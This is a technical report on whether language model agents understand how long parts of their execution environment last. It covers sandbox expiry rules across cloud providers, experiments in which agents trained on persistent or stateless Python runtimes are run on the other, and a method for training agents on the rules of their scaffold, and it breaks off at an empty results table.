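# Whether language model agents understand how long their own execution environment lasts

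## How long each part of an agent's environment lasts

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only reads and writes text. If a user asks for a bug fix, the model might reply with a command that lists the project's files. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the model ends the task or a limit stops it. Many agents work on rented cloud machines that exist for a single task, and the operator then erases the machine and everything still on it. An agent can therefore do a task correctly but deliver nothing, because it left the result somewhere that was about to be erased. There is little direct evidence on how well agents understand this, and interpreting it requires some knowledge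 of what disappears, when, and why.

The software around the model is the scaffold, often called the "harness". *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a design for saving and restoring the state of agents, describes the scaffold's basic loop. The scaffold calls the model with a context made up of instructions, earlier actions and tool results, works out from the reply which tool to run, and puts the result into the next context. Some tools act on the local machine, others on remote services such as a calendar or a database. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and therefore the most text the model can take into account at once. The execution environment is everything the agent acts in and through during a run: the machine with its files and running programs, the agent's credentials, and the context window.

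*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes between the model, the scaffold, the environment and the delegating user because changing the scaffold can alter the outcome even when the model stays the same. This distinction matters here because a model receives information about its machine only through the scaffold.

A sandbox is an isolated virtual machine or container in which the agent's commands run. In the usual arrangement, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the scaffold starts a container from an image (a stored template with the necessary software), runs the agent's commands inside it and removes it when the task ends. The conversation with the model is normally stored elsewhere. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a system for running many agents on one computer, separates the "logical" agent from its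 sandbox. The logical agent consists of the records in an outside controller plus a durable workspace, while the sandbox holds running processes, caches and open connections. The logical agent can continue on a different machine after its sandbox is gone.

### Why operators erase sandboxes

The first reason to erase an agent's environment after use is safety. Code that a model has just written can delete files, leak passwords or loop forever, and *Run Code-Execution Sandboxes for AI Agents*, from the cloud hosting company Railway, points out that a simple mistake in the code is enough to cause this. On a disposable machine, the damage stays on that machine. Erasure also protects users from one another. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, gives every user session its own small virtual machine (a microVM). According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service terminates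 that machine and clears its memory when the session ends, so that no data can leak into the next one. Railway adds that erasure makes results reproducible, because an agent that starts each task in a fresh, identical environment is not affected by leftovers from the last run.

Operators also have a financial reason to remove sandboxes that look idle. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's next reply, and its sandbox occupies memory during the wait. Zhang and colleagues recorded a programming agent at work and found that after a burst of 469 megabytes during one action, roughly 150 megabytes stayed in use while the processor did almost nothing. They also compared keeping sandboxes between actions with tearing them down and rebuilding them. Keeping the sandbox was faster with one task running, but with twenty at once, the retained memory accumulated until competition for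 it eliminated the advantage. Vercel, another hosting company, doesn't count time spent waiting for a model as processor time, but it charges for the session's memory throughout. Removing sandboxes that look idle can lose work, because one of them may hold the only copy.

### What ends each layer

Zhu and Cai caution that different kinds of persistence, such as conversation context, a resumable task record and lasting authority, are not interchangeable. The parts of a machine also persist differently, and this section covers them roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

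Variables in an interpreter are the most easily lost. Agents that analyse data often work in a Python session, where they load a table into a variable and use it again several steps later. The variable exists only in that session's memory, so a crash or restart clears it. Some scaffolds also start a fresh interpreter for every action. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) studies the runtime contract, which is the rule that determines what carries over from one action to the next. When a container in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* expires, its Python objects are lost too. The developer cannot reactivate the container and has to create a new one and upload the files again.

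A process that the agent starts from the shell, such as a web server or a long test run, lasts until it finishes, someone kills it or the machine stops. The shell also has a working directory and environment variables, which are named settings that it passes to the programs it starts. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, a system that runs agents as ordinary Unix processes, sorts an agent's state into tiers by how long it lasts. Process memory clears when the process exits or replaces itself, environment variables pass to the replacement and to child processes, and files outlast both memory and variables. Saving the disk does not bring processes back. For example, container sandboxes from the provider Daytona keep their files when they stop and restart but lose their memory.

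Helper agents can be processes too. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) examines teams of agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a lead agent assigns work to helpers. Restarting the session ends the helpers, but in recent versions the team's task list stays on disk. Claude Code's documentation warns that the lead may then try to message helpers that no longer exist.

A long run fills the context window, and the scaffold then drops older text or condenses it into a summary, a step known as compaction. *Agent Team Work Zone* calls compaction "a softer form of the same loss", since the summary can blur the agent's role, its current task and what it has promised to do. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of losing earlier results entirely. They gave four models chains of small steps in which later steps needed earlier results, and had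 the scaffold keep only the most recent results in view. In a task of storing and recalling values, with no means of recovery, the models got 11.3% of the affected steps right on average. Putting the missing value back raised this to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%, so the missing information caused the errors, not the length of the prompt. One 64-step run of additions contained 19 errors at steps with a missing input and 26 more at steps where the model added correctly but used wrong numbers from earlier steps.

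In one of these runs, a GPT-5.6 model answered 3090 instead of the correct 6392 and did not mention the missing input. This is only weak evidence of what the model believed, because it may have noticed the gap without saying so.

In Ke's scheme, the context is part of process memory and is lost when the process ends. But if an outside controller holds the conversation, the context can outlive the local disk. The agent then has a detailed record of creating files on a machine that no longer exists. Guo and colleagues run into this problem when they restore a machine to an earlier state, because the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist. Keeping that history unchanged can mislead the agent, but deleting it loses what the agent learned from failed attempts.

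Local disk holds the agent's files, the packages it has installed and any work it has not yet sent elsewhere. The disk is lost when the provider deletes the machine, but providers differ on whether stopping a machine also deletes its disk. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, which covers the older 0.x version of its toolkit, a container stops after ten idle minutes, and the next request starts a fresh one without the old files. Vercel by default saves the files in a snapshot when a session stops and restores them at the next start. E2B, which specialises in sandboxes for agents, deletes the sandbox at timeout unless the developer has chosen to pause it, which preserves both files and memory. The setting that determines what survives is in the developer's code, where the agent may never see it. Saved copies also expire. Vercel's snapshots last 30 days from their last use by default.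 According to Modal's *Snapshots*, file snapshots last 30 days from creation and memory snapshots last 7 days.

A commit is a recorded version of a set of files in Git, a version control system. At first it exists only on the local disk and lasts only as long as the disk does. Pushing the commit copies it to a server such as GitHub. The copy is part of what Guo and colleagues call remote state, which the service provider owns and the agent can reach only through the service. It survives the erasure of the sandbox and lasts until someone deletes the repository, or deletes or overwrites the branch that holds it. Pushing does not copy edits that the agent never committed, so they remain only on the sandbox's disk.

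External storage covers databases, file stores and separately managed disks. According to Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage*, deleting a sandbox detaches its disk and leaves the contents in place for the next sandbox. Such storage lasts until its owner or a retention rule deletes it, so it is the safest place for large results. Storage labelled "persistent" does not always outlast the sandbox. According to Lens' *Storage, health, and revisions*, a "persistent volume" survives stops, restarts and software upgrades, but the platform deletes it along with the sandbox.

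### Planned expiry, idle reclaim and failure

The limits below come from the providers' own documentation. They change often, and the default is usually much shorter than the maximum.

| Provider | Default limit | Longest setting | What the provider does at the limit, by default | Documentation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5 minutes | 1 hour (Hobby plan), 24 hours (Pro) | Deletes the sandbox | Undated |
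| Vercel | 5 minutes | 45 minutes (Hobby), 24 hours (Pro and Enterprise) | Stops the machine and saves its files | 29 June 2026 |
| AWS AgentCore | 8 hours in total, 15 minutes idle | 8 hours (microVMs), 14 days (instances) | Terminates the machine; its disk goes too | Undated |
| OpenAI containers | 20 minutes without use | None given | Discards the data for good | Undated |

A limit on total running time, such as the eight hours at AWS, is set when the machine starts, and software can often look it up. For example, a program that uses Vercel's sandboxes can check how many milliseconds remain and extend the session up to the plan's maximum. But the scaffold usually makes this check, and the remaining time reaches the model only if the scaffold writes it into the context or provides a tool for checking it.

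An agent can also know the rule for idle reclaim in advance, but the timing depends on what the agent does and what the provider counts as activity. According to Modal's *Sandboxes*, a running command that the scaffold started counts, and so does an open network connection through one of Modal's tunnels. At OpenAI, retrieving the container is enough to reset the idle timer. AWS counts background work if the agent's own code reports that it is busy when it answers regular health checks. On Railway, background processes alone do not postpone the end, and the default idle limit on the Hobby and Pro plans is 30 minutes, according to Alchemy's *Railway.Sandbox reference*, a third-party guide. If an agent there starts a two-hour job in the background, closes its connection and waits, Railway can remove the machine while the job is still running. To foresee this, the agent would need to know how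 Railway defines "idle" as well as the time limit.

An agent's environment can end unexpectedly. Modal lists running out of memory among the reasons a sandbox ends, AWS terminates machines that fail its health checks, and Cloudflare may replace a container during normal operations, for example after some software updates. An agent cannot know beforehand when such an event will happen, so it is unfair to count the failure itself as a lapse of understanding. But an agent can know that failures happen, save work early, and check its environment after an interruption. It needs to check because a replacement may look like the original from its session or identifier. On AWS, the session stays valid but the next call gets a new machine, and on Cloudflare, the sandbox keeps its identifier but loses its old processes and local files.

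### The earliest expiry decides

Most artefacts, meaning anything the agent produces that someone may need later, depend on several layers at once. An artefact is usable only until the earliest expiry among the things it depends on. If artefact *a* needs all of *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and *E* is the time at which each of them expires, then

*E*(*a*) = min{*E*(*d*₁), …, *E*(*d*ₙ)}.

Suppose a sandbox starts at 14:00 and is deleted when it reaches its one-hour limit. At 14:20 the agent writes a table, results.csv, to the local disk. At 14:30 it commits a script, plot.py, and pushes the commit to GitHub. The table is usable only until 15:00, because the disk is deleted with the sandbox. The script remains available after that because it is stored on GitHub's server. If the agent had committed the script without pushing it, the script would also have been lost at 15:00.

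Now suppose plot.py draws its chart from results.csv, and the agent left the table out of the commit. The next day the user can still read the script, but it can't draw the chart because the table is gone. If the provider also reclaims sandboxes after 15 idle minutes, and the agent's last action was at 14:32, the deadline becomes 14:47. A download link or an access token would add its own expiry time.

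The formula covers only things the artefact needs jointly. If there are independent copies, the artefact lasts as long as the longest-lived copy, so pushing the table as well would have solved the problem. The result is also only an upper bound, because a failure can come first.

### What counts as understanding

In this report, an agent counts as understanding how long its environment lasts if it can say which parts will survive, plans accordingly, and notices when the facts change.

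The tests need different evidence, and an agent can pass one while failing another. An agent that describes its sandbox correctly may only be repeating its instructions. Similarly, an agent may save its work because it pushes every commit out of habit, or because its scaffold pushes automatically, without understanding when the machine will end. To test whether an agent notices changes, an experimenter has to make one during the run, such as replacing the machine, and then watch whether the agent checks. Cloudflare advises developers to confirm that the files they need still exist before using them and to recreate any that are missing, which an agent with a command line can do in one step.

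An agent that notices a loss may still fail to repair it. Mehrotra and colleagues ran 88 trials in which the model could rebuild a missing result by choosing which earlier results to read back, while the scaffold did the arithmetic. The model succeeded in 69 trials, always with the fewest possible reads, and stopped before recovering the result in the other 19. These trials involved values missing from the context, not erased machines, but they are a reason to record separately whether an agent detects a loss and whether it finishes the repair.

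An agent can assume that part of its environment will last longer than it does. It might leave the only copy of a report on a disk that the provider is about to delete, or wait for a helper whose process has ended. Often, work disappears or becomes unreachable without the agent or the user learning of it at the time. An agent can also assume that something is gone when it is still there, and reload data that is still in memory or reinstall software that is still on the disk. It can make the same mistake when a connection drops. At E2B, the connection that carries a command's output can close while the sandbox and the command keep running, in which case the agent should reconnect. If it assumes that the sandbox is gone, it will start the job again, perhaps while the first one is still running.

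The first error can destroy the work itself, while the second usually wastes time and computing. That difference supports OpenAI's advice to developers to treat its containers as ephemeral, meaning that their contents will be erased. The advice is a sound default for an agent that knows nothing about its machine. But if the machine's files do persist, an agent that follows the advice will be safe but wasteful, and will fail the first test if asked what will survive.

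## Agents trained on one runtime and run on another

Current agent systems differ in whether Python variables persist between code runs. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a language model that controls a robot by writing Python in an interpreter that keeps every variable, import and function until the episode ends. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) trains a model to use Python as a tool, and runs each piece of code in a stateless subprocess for at most 30 seconds, so no variables carry over to the next run. If a model moved from one such system to the other, its habits about where to keep intermediate results would be wrong, even though its weights and the kind of task were the same.

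In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues trained agents under one of two rules for what the runtime keeps, ran them under the other, and measured how much worse they performed. They also tried to fix the problem, first by keeping the variables that would have been lost and then by telling the agent that it still had them.

### Two runtimes, two sets of traces

In each turn of the experiment, the agent writes a block of Python, which may call the task's tools, and then reads the printed output or the error message. Under the persistent contract, variables that the agent creates in one turn are still available in the next. Under the stateless contract, the agent loses its variables between turns but keeps its progress in the task.

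Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent, usually a stronger "teacher" model, solving similar tasks. The trained model learns to imitate the teacher's code, including how it stores data. In a persistent trace, the teacher fills a table in one turn and refers to it in a later one, whereas in a stateless trace it has to print the table, rebuild it from the transcript or call the tools again.

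For each of 1,000 puzzles, May and colleagues produced one trace under each runtime, with identical task text and tools. They kept a puzzle only if both traces passed the same checks for validity, quality and length. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the persistent traces and another on the stateless ones. They ran each copy under both runtimes, so training and deployment matched in two of the four conditions.

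The main task is Opaque Knapsack, a variant of a classic packing problem. The agent gets a list of 40 to 65 items and has to choose a set with the highest possible total value that stays under a weight limit. It cannot see an item's weight, value or class until it inspects the item with a tool call. Only some classes are allowed, and the agent has to work out which. A budget limits how many different items it may inspect, but inspecting the same item again doesn't count. The score is the value of the agent's selection divided by the best possible value. The obvious approach is to write a loop that inspects many items, collect the results in a table and compute a selection from it.

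The experimenters varied the number of tool calls that a single block of code may make. When a block reaches this cap, the interpreter stops it before the next call. Printed output stays in the transcript, and the runtime contract determines whether variables are kept. At most 4% of turns hit the limit when the cap was 80, compared with 15% to 71%, depending on the condition, when it was 25. The teacher had produced the training traces with a cap of 25.

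The prompt included an instruction that stated the runtime mode and worked examples that suited that runtime, and a banner described the runtime's state. A persistent-trained agent on the stateless runtime therefore had a correct description of its environment from the start.

### What the mismatch cost

Write P for persistent and S for stateless, with the training runtime first and the deployment runtime second. *Q*ₚₛ(*c*) is then the average score of the persistent-trained agent on the stateless runtime when the cap is *c*. The runtime gap is the quality this agent loses by moving:

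*G*(*c*) = *Q*ₚₚ(*c*) − *Q*ₚₛ(*c*).

The table gives averages over the same 25 puzzles in every condition. Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a rough measure of cost.

| Trained on | Run on | Score, cap 80 | Score, cap 25 | Tokens per episode, cap 80 | Tokens per episode, cap 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 | 37,000 | 113,000 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 | 162,000 | 498,000 |
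| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 | 128,000 | 288,000 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 | 146,000 | 172,000 |

With the loose cap, the main effect of the move on the persistent-trained agent is that it uses 4.4 times as many tokens as it does on the runtime it was trained on. It keeps rebuilding a table that the persistent runtime would have kept. On 3.8 turns per episode, its code refers to a variable that the reset has deleted, and Python returns an error. Its score falls by 0.15 before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.32, so the real loss of quality could be close to zero.

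With the tight cap, the same agent's score on the same puzzles drops to 0.07, while on the runtime it was trained on it still scores 0.66, a gap of 0.59 (interval 0.46 to 0.71). A developer who had tested the agent only at the cap of 80 would have expected a larger bill but not the near-total failure.

Perhaps the persistent runtime is simply easier for any agent. The stateless-trained agent serves as a check on that, and May and colleagues subtract its own difference between the two runtimes:

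*D*(*c*) = (*Q*ₚₚ − *Q*ₚₛ) − (*Q*ₛₚ − *Q*ₛₛ).

The benefit of persistence depended on having trained with it. *D* is zero when persistence helps both agents equally. At the tight cap, the stateless-trained agent did worse on the persistent runtime, scoring 0.12 there and 0.26 on the stateless runtime, so *D*(25) is 0.59 + 0.14 = 0.73. At the loose cap, *D* is 0.43.

The stateless-trained agent scored low on its own runtime partly because it ran out of context. It keeps its records in the transcript instead of the interpreter, which protects them from the reset but makes the transcript longer. In the logs for the cap of 25, nearly half of its attempted turns failed because the transcript had outgrown the context limit.

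The pattern appeared again in repeat experiments. Fresh runs of the same agents gave gaps of 0.08 at the loose cap and 0.63 at the tight one. Agents built on Mistral-7B gave 0.14 and 0.64, and agents built on Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.18 and 0.58. Retraining with different random seeds did not change the direction of the effect, although that comparison used only eight puzzles.

### How an episode fails

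If inspecting every item in a puzzle takes 61 tool calls, an agent with a cap of 80 calls per turn can inspect them all in one turn. If the reset then deletes its table, the agent can rebuild the whole table and make its selection within a single turn, which is wasteful but works.

The interpreter stops the loop once it reaches the cap of 25 calls. On the persistent runtime, the partial table survives into the next turn, so the agent can continue with the remaining items and finish the sweep in three turns. On the stateless runtime, the table is gone, so the agent asks for the list of items again, restarts its loop from the top, and reaches the cap at about the same place. The reset then deletes the new table too.

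Across the 25 puzzles, the persistent-trained agent averaged 681 inspection calls per episode on the stateless runtime but reached only 25.7 different items. That is barely more than one turn's worth of calls, as expected if the agent kept starting from the beginning. About 96% of its inspections were repeats. It requested the list of items 30.8 times per episode, and in 23 of the 25 episodes it was still running when it reached the 40-turn limit.

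The agent had enough calls, since 40 turns of 25 calls allow 1,000 and the task needs roughly 50 observations. When May and colleagues raised the limit to as many as 160 turns and allowed more running time, the score hardly changed.

The agent inspected enough items to do reasonably well. An exact solver given only those items could have reached 0.71 of the optimum on average. The agent achieved about 9% of what was possible with the items it had inspected, compared with 80% for the same agent on the runtime it was trained on. Most of the loss came after inspection, when the agent should have been working out the allowed classes and choosing items.

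The agent sometimes wrongly assumed that its variables were still there, and 5.4 of its roughly 35 turns per episode ended in a missing-variable error. In most turns, though, it did not try to use the deleted table. It fetched the data again, which is what an agent should do if it has accepted that the data is gone. It lacked a technique for carrying partial work across a reset. Printed output survives, so it could have printed each record, copied the records into its next block of code and continued from item 26. The stateless traces contained techniques of this kind, but this agent had never trained on them.

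The experiment shows what the agent did and how the runtime affected its work. Nobody asked the agent what it expected to persist, so we can only infer its beliefs.

### When a tight cap turns waste into failure

In the settings they tried, May and colleagues found this collapse only when the cap interrupted something the agent meant to finish in one go and the agent on its familiar runtime could resume from what survived. Without an interruption, the agent only has to rebuild what a reset erased. If the surviving variables don't help it resume, the tight cap also hurts the agent on the persistent runtime, so there is no reason for the gap between the runtimes to grow.

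They ran two more tasks as controls. In Navigation, the agent explores a network of places with traps, keys and a locked gate, and keeps a map as its working record. In Rule Diagnosis, it probes a hidden mathematical rule and records its probes and a hypothesis, which it revises when it finds a counterexample. An agent can gather the Knapsack table in one long sweep, but in these two tasks each answer affects what is worth asking next. The agent builds these records by revising them, and a limit on calls per turn affects them differently from the Knapsack table.

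Tightening the cap did not clearly widen the gap in either task. Between the cap of 80 and the cap of 25, the gap went from 0.30 to 0.13 in Navigation and from 0.27 to 0.38 in Rule Diagnosis. Both changes are compatible with zero, but they are imprecise because each rests on 16 puzzles. The interval for the change in Rule Diagnosis runs from −0.17 to +0.39, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. For comparison, the change in Opaque Knapsack was +0.44, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.65.

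The control tasks also suggest that a mismatch can reduce quality as well as efficiency, even when the cap is loose. At the cap of 80, the estimated loss of quality in both tasks was larger than the 0.15 in Opaque Knapsack. Lost variables can ruin a task by causing a long inspection loop that reaches the cap, but this is probably not the only way.

### Keeping the variables, and saying so

To keep the reset from destroying the partial table, May and colleagues built a third runtime that normally resets after every turn but carries the variables into the next turn when the cap has cut a turn off. The variables last only for that next turn unless the cap cuts it off too. The loop does not resume, and nothing records which item was next. The banner is unchanged, so it still describes a reset runtime with no live variables.

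In a second version, the scaffold added the names of the surviving variables to the output the agent reads after a cut-off turn. This comes close to testing directly whether information about the environment helps. The experimenters fixed the design and the interpretation of each possible outcome before running it. All conditions used the persistent-trained agent, the cap of 25 and the same 25 puzzles. The two batches ran separately, so scores are comparable only within a batch. A restart means the agent asked for the item list again after a cut-off turn, before inspecting anything new.

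| Condition | Batch | Score | Share of cut-off turns followed by a restart | Turns per episode with a missing-variable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 1 | 0.038 | 0.76 | 9.6 |
| Stateless, variables kept silently | 1 | 0.132 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Persistent | 1 | 0.575 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Stateless, variables kept silently (rerun) | 2 | 0.081 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| Stateless, variables kept and named | 2 | 0.080 | 0.31 | 5.0 |

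Silently keeping the variables reduced missing-variable errors in the turns after a cut-off from 6.2 per episode to zero. But the score rose only from 0.038 to 0.132, which closes 17% of the gap to the persistent runtime, with an interval from 1% to 36%. Even that figure is uncertain, because when the experimenters reran the silent condition with the same random seeds, it scored 0.051 lower, more than half the original gain.

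The restarts did not become rarer, but the banner falsely stated that no variables had survived, so starting again was sensible for an agent that trusted it. The silent version therefore shows that surviving state is of little use to an agent that has no reason to look for it. Because the banner was wrong, the result is not evidence that the agent misunderstood an accurate description.

When the message named what had survived, restarts fell from 86% to 31% of cut-off turns, so the message clearly affected what the agent did next. The score barely changed, with a difference of −0.001 and an interval from −0.129 to +0.121. The agent inspected 29.6 different items per episode instead of 28.0, and 92% of episodes still ended at the turn limit, the same share as before.

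May and colleagues conclude that an agent needs surviving state, a notice that it survived, and a learned way of resuming from it. They qualify this conclusion because the announced version gave mixed signals. One line listed the live variables, but the banner still described a reset and the worked examples still showed rebuilding from scratch. They did not test a prompt that consistently explained the new rule, a saved note of the next item to inspect, or a runtime that continued the interrupted loop by itself, any of which might have worked better.

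Mehrotra and colleagues saw similar half-finished recoveries with values missing from the context.

### Agents that don't use what survives

An earlier version of *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* included more detailed measurements of the opposite mistake, in which agents treat surviving variables as lost. It used 100 easy and 100 hard Opaque Knapsack puzzles, and the hard ones had 80 to 120 items.

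When the stateless-trained agent ran on a persistent runtime, it imported its libraries again at every step. Its variables now survived between turns, but by the experimenters' measure, it never reused them. On the hard puzzles, it used about 54,700 tokens per episode, compared with 18,600 for the persistent-trained agent on the same runtime. The difference between their scores, 72.5% and 75.4% of the optimum, was not statistically significant.

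The scaffold in that version also gave the agent a short status report with every result. It listed the variables that had existed after the last step and, separately, those that the agent could still use. On the persistent runtime the two lists were identical. On the stateless runtime the list of usable variables was always empty, yet the persistent-trained agent still referred to deleted variables in about 80% of episodes. No other combination of training and runtime produced any such errors. On the persistent runtime, the stateless-trained agent received a correct list of live variables but did not use them.

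Accurate status information therefore failed to correct either habit. On the stateless runtime, the two agents used almost the same number of tokens on hard puzzles, about 67,900 each, so token counts would not have revealed which habit was at work. The stateless-trained agent used its tokens for orderly rebuilding, while the persistent-trained agent used many of its tokens on errors and attempts to recover. Of the persistent-trained agent's 100 hard episodes, 49 ended in a suboptimal answer after a run dominated by such errors.

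The two versions differ on one point, the effect of moving a stateless-trained agent to the persistent runtime. In the later experiment, the move cut the agent's score from 0.51 to 0.23 at the loose cap. In the earlier one, it caused no measurable drop. The persistent runtime takes no variables away from such an agent, so the later drop probably has to do with the unfamiliar instructions and examples that came with the runtime, though neither version isolates the cause.

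### How far the result carries

That unexplained drop shows the main weakness of the later design. The instruction, the banner and the examples all changed along with the runtime, so a comparison between runtimes measures the combined effect of these changes. If the changes in text alone can halve one agent's score, some of the other agent's collapse may also come from unfamiliar text rather than missing variables. Silently keeping the variables had only a weak effect, which is consistent with that explanation. The comparison between the two caps is cleaner because the agent, runtime and prompt all stay the same. It shows that the same mismatch can do minor or severe harm depending on the cap, which the agent's developer may never have considered.

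The agents were also small, and each was trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. In the earlier version, they ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Fine-tuning was needed because without it Qwen3-8B scored below 8% of the optimum on either runtime, too low to infer anything about its assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that training on traces can instil a strong expectation about persistence, but not what a large general-purpose model expects before it is trained for a particular runtime.

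Other evidence suggests that training on traces is a large part of the problem. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions available to agents in 16 environments without changing what the actions did. The prompt gave the new names with full descriptions. On an online shopping task, the score of AgentLM-14B, which was trained on traces with the old names, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms as the new names and to 3.1 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved slightly in both cases. Some trained agents kept using the old names, much as the persistent-trained agent kept referring to deleted variables.

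General models were also affected, however. GPT-5-mini coped with synonyms on the shopping task, but its score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols. Gu and colleagues also found environments in which trained agents still performed well. And names are a much shallower feature of an environment than persistence, because an agent can copy a new name from the prompt but has to reorganise its work to cope with a new runtime contract.

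Larger systems do have problems when variables fail to persist. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses about a dataset and test them in Python. The stateless setting produced 1,213 errors, mainly from references to undefined variables and conflicting definitions of the same feature. It also used 3.9 times as much context per iteration as a persistent interpreter and took 2.7 times as long. These figures show that losing state hampers a realistic application, but they are weaker evidence about understanding, because an error count does not distinguish an agent that expected the variable to be there from one that had lost track of it.

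Variables also differ from the files and machines that matter most in cloud work. The stateless runtime resets after every turn, so the agent gets dozens of chances in one episode to see the rule in action and adjust. A sandbox's deletion may happen only once, after the agent's last action, and give it no feedback. The agent in the experiment failed even with repeated feedback. But a coding agent that loses its interpreter can often reload its work from disk, so the size of the collapse in Opaque Knapsack doesn't show how often real agents lose files.

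The experimenters changed the runtime deliberately and announced the change, but real services can change it without notice. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a service that is supposed to give each session its own terminal, which remembers the working directory from one command to the next. If the service fails to create the terminal, it runs the command in a separate process and keeps nothing for the next one. In a test with 40 new sessions, the first ten got a terminal and the other thirty did not. No field in the response distinguishes the two cases, and the failure does not appear in the service's ordinary log.

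The only visible sign was the call time, which was about 258 milliseconds with a terminal and about 3 or 4 without one. An agent could hardly be expected to draw the right conclusion from that, but it could find out by changing the directory in one call and printing the current directory in the next. The test measured the service and did not evaluate any model. Still, it describes a situation in which a correct instruction about the runtime would become false for some sessions, and an agent would do better to check than to rely on its prompt.

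### No benchmark asks the question directly

No published benchmark appears to test whether a model can correctly predict which of its files, variables or processes will persist. Existing tests address this only indirectly.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants over a series of episodes, each starting in a fresh session. It compares runs with and without access to what the agent retained from earlier episodes, keeping the model, prompt, tools and limits the same. The difference in results measures how much the retained material helps. The agent never has to say what it retained, and it could benefit from a memory without being able to predict that the memory would last.

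*ContractBench*, a SecurityLab-UCD benchmark listed in the Inspect Evals catalogue, comes closer on time limits. Its 33 tasks involve items, such as presigned URLs and access tokens, that expire on a simulated clock, and a program checks the request log to see whether the agent used them in time. Because this tests behaviour, an agent that always uses a link immediately will pass the timing part even if it doesn't know that links expire.

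A small addition to the experiment with the surviving variables would test the agent's understanding directly. After a cut-off turn, the experimenter could ask the agent to list the variables it can still use before it writes any more code. If the agent lists them correctly but then starts again from the first item, it understands its environment and lacks a method for using what is left. If the list is wrong, the agent has false beliefs about its environment. The present results are consistent with both cases, which need different remedies. The same question would work for files before a sandbox stops, or for a server the agent has left running in the background.

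Even the correct answer can be hard to establish for processes. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviews what the documentation of existing agent benchmarks specifies about resetting and retaining state. Some benchmarks have explicit rules, such as resetting the container between runs. For at least one benchmark that lets agents start long computations and background processes, the review found no statement of what happens to processes that are still running. The documentation therefore can't be used to grade a model's answer about whether its background job on that benchmark would survive.

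## Training agents on the rules of their runtime

The agent trained in a persistent runtime in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* learned to rely on stored variables by imitating example runs, and it kept doing so even when given a correct description of its new runtime. Training might also be able to teach an agent correct expectations about its runtime. In *Harness Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote out the rules of a scaffold as text and trained a model on that text together with the actions. The trained agent completed far more tasks on that scaffold, but the rules covered only the order of work and when to stop, not what persists in the runtime.

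### What an ordinary trace leaves out

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a scaffold requires the agent to look up item 42 before it gives a final answer, and the lookup returns 7. An ordinary training trace contains the lookup, the result and the answer, and a model that imitates it learns to produce them in that order. The trace doesn't show whether the scaffold would have rejected an answer given without the lookup. A control document, which is a short text describing the state of the run just before the model acts, adds this information.

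| Moment | Next action in the trace | Control document |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | Look up item 42 | Lookup pending, final answer blocked |
| Before the second model call | Give the final answer | Lookup complete, final answer ready |

A model that lacks this information may repeat work it has already completed, or stop while required work is still pending.

Some fields in a control document come from the run so far, such as which tools the agent has called and which calls failed. The program that writes the document fills in other fields using the recorded solution. It compares the run with that solution to mark what is still pending, and uses the recorded next action to mark which calls are ready and whether the agent may finish. An agent in live use has no recorded solution. A model trained on these documents therefore learns how solutions to such tasks usually go as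 well as how the scaffold works, and the experiments don't separate the two.

### From recorded runs to a trained model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, given information that the student doesn't get. In Harness Policy Distillation, this information is the control document.

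The procedure starts by replaying a successful recorded run through the scaffold. The scaffold sets up the task as usual but receives recorded actions and tool outputs instead of live ones. Just before each point where the scaffold would call the model, a program captures the state of the run and writes the control document.

At each of these points, the frozen model reads the normal context plus the document and proposes two actions. A checker accepts a proposal only if the scaffold can execute it and it matches the recorded action in its tool names, all its arguments and its decision to continue or finish. If both proposals pass, the one whose remaining text is closer to the recording becomes the training target. If neither passes, the procedure restarts the teacher one recorded turn later. The first attempt succeeded for 87.9% of the recorded runs, and the procedure had covered all of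 them by the fifth. The replay advances using the recorded action rather than the teacher's, which keeps the run on a path that worked.

This check prevents the teacher from replacing a recorded tool call with a better one, so the teacher contributes only the surrounding text and the wording of answers.

One student model then practises three tasks at every point. It produces the target action from the normal context, produces the same action with the control document in view, and writes the control document from the normal context alone. The training loss is the average

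*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃) / 3,

where each term measures how improbable the student finds the correct text for one task, per token. Only the first task resembles deployment, because the deployed agent gets no control document. The other two should push the model to work out the state of the run for itself and act on it.

### Results on the scaffold it trained for

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,703 tasks from TRAJECT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, which gave 17,599 decision points. They tested it on 583 other tasks in the same scaffold, called Pi. Task success means that the agent makes the required calls, gives exactly one final answer that overlaps sufficiently with the reference answer, and exits properly. Runtime compliance depends only on the calls and the ending, not on the content of the answer.

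| Training | Task success (%) | Runtime compliance (%) | Answer overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
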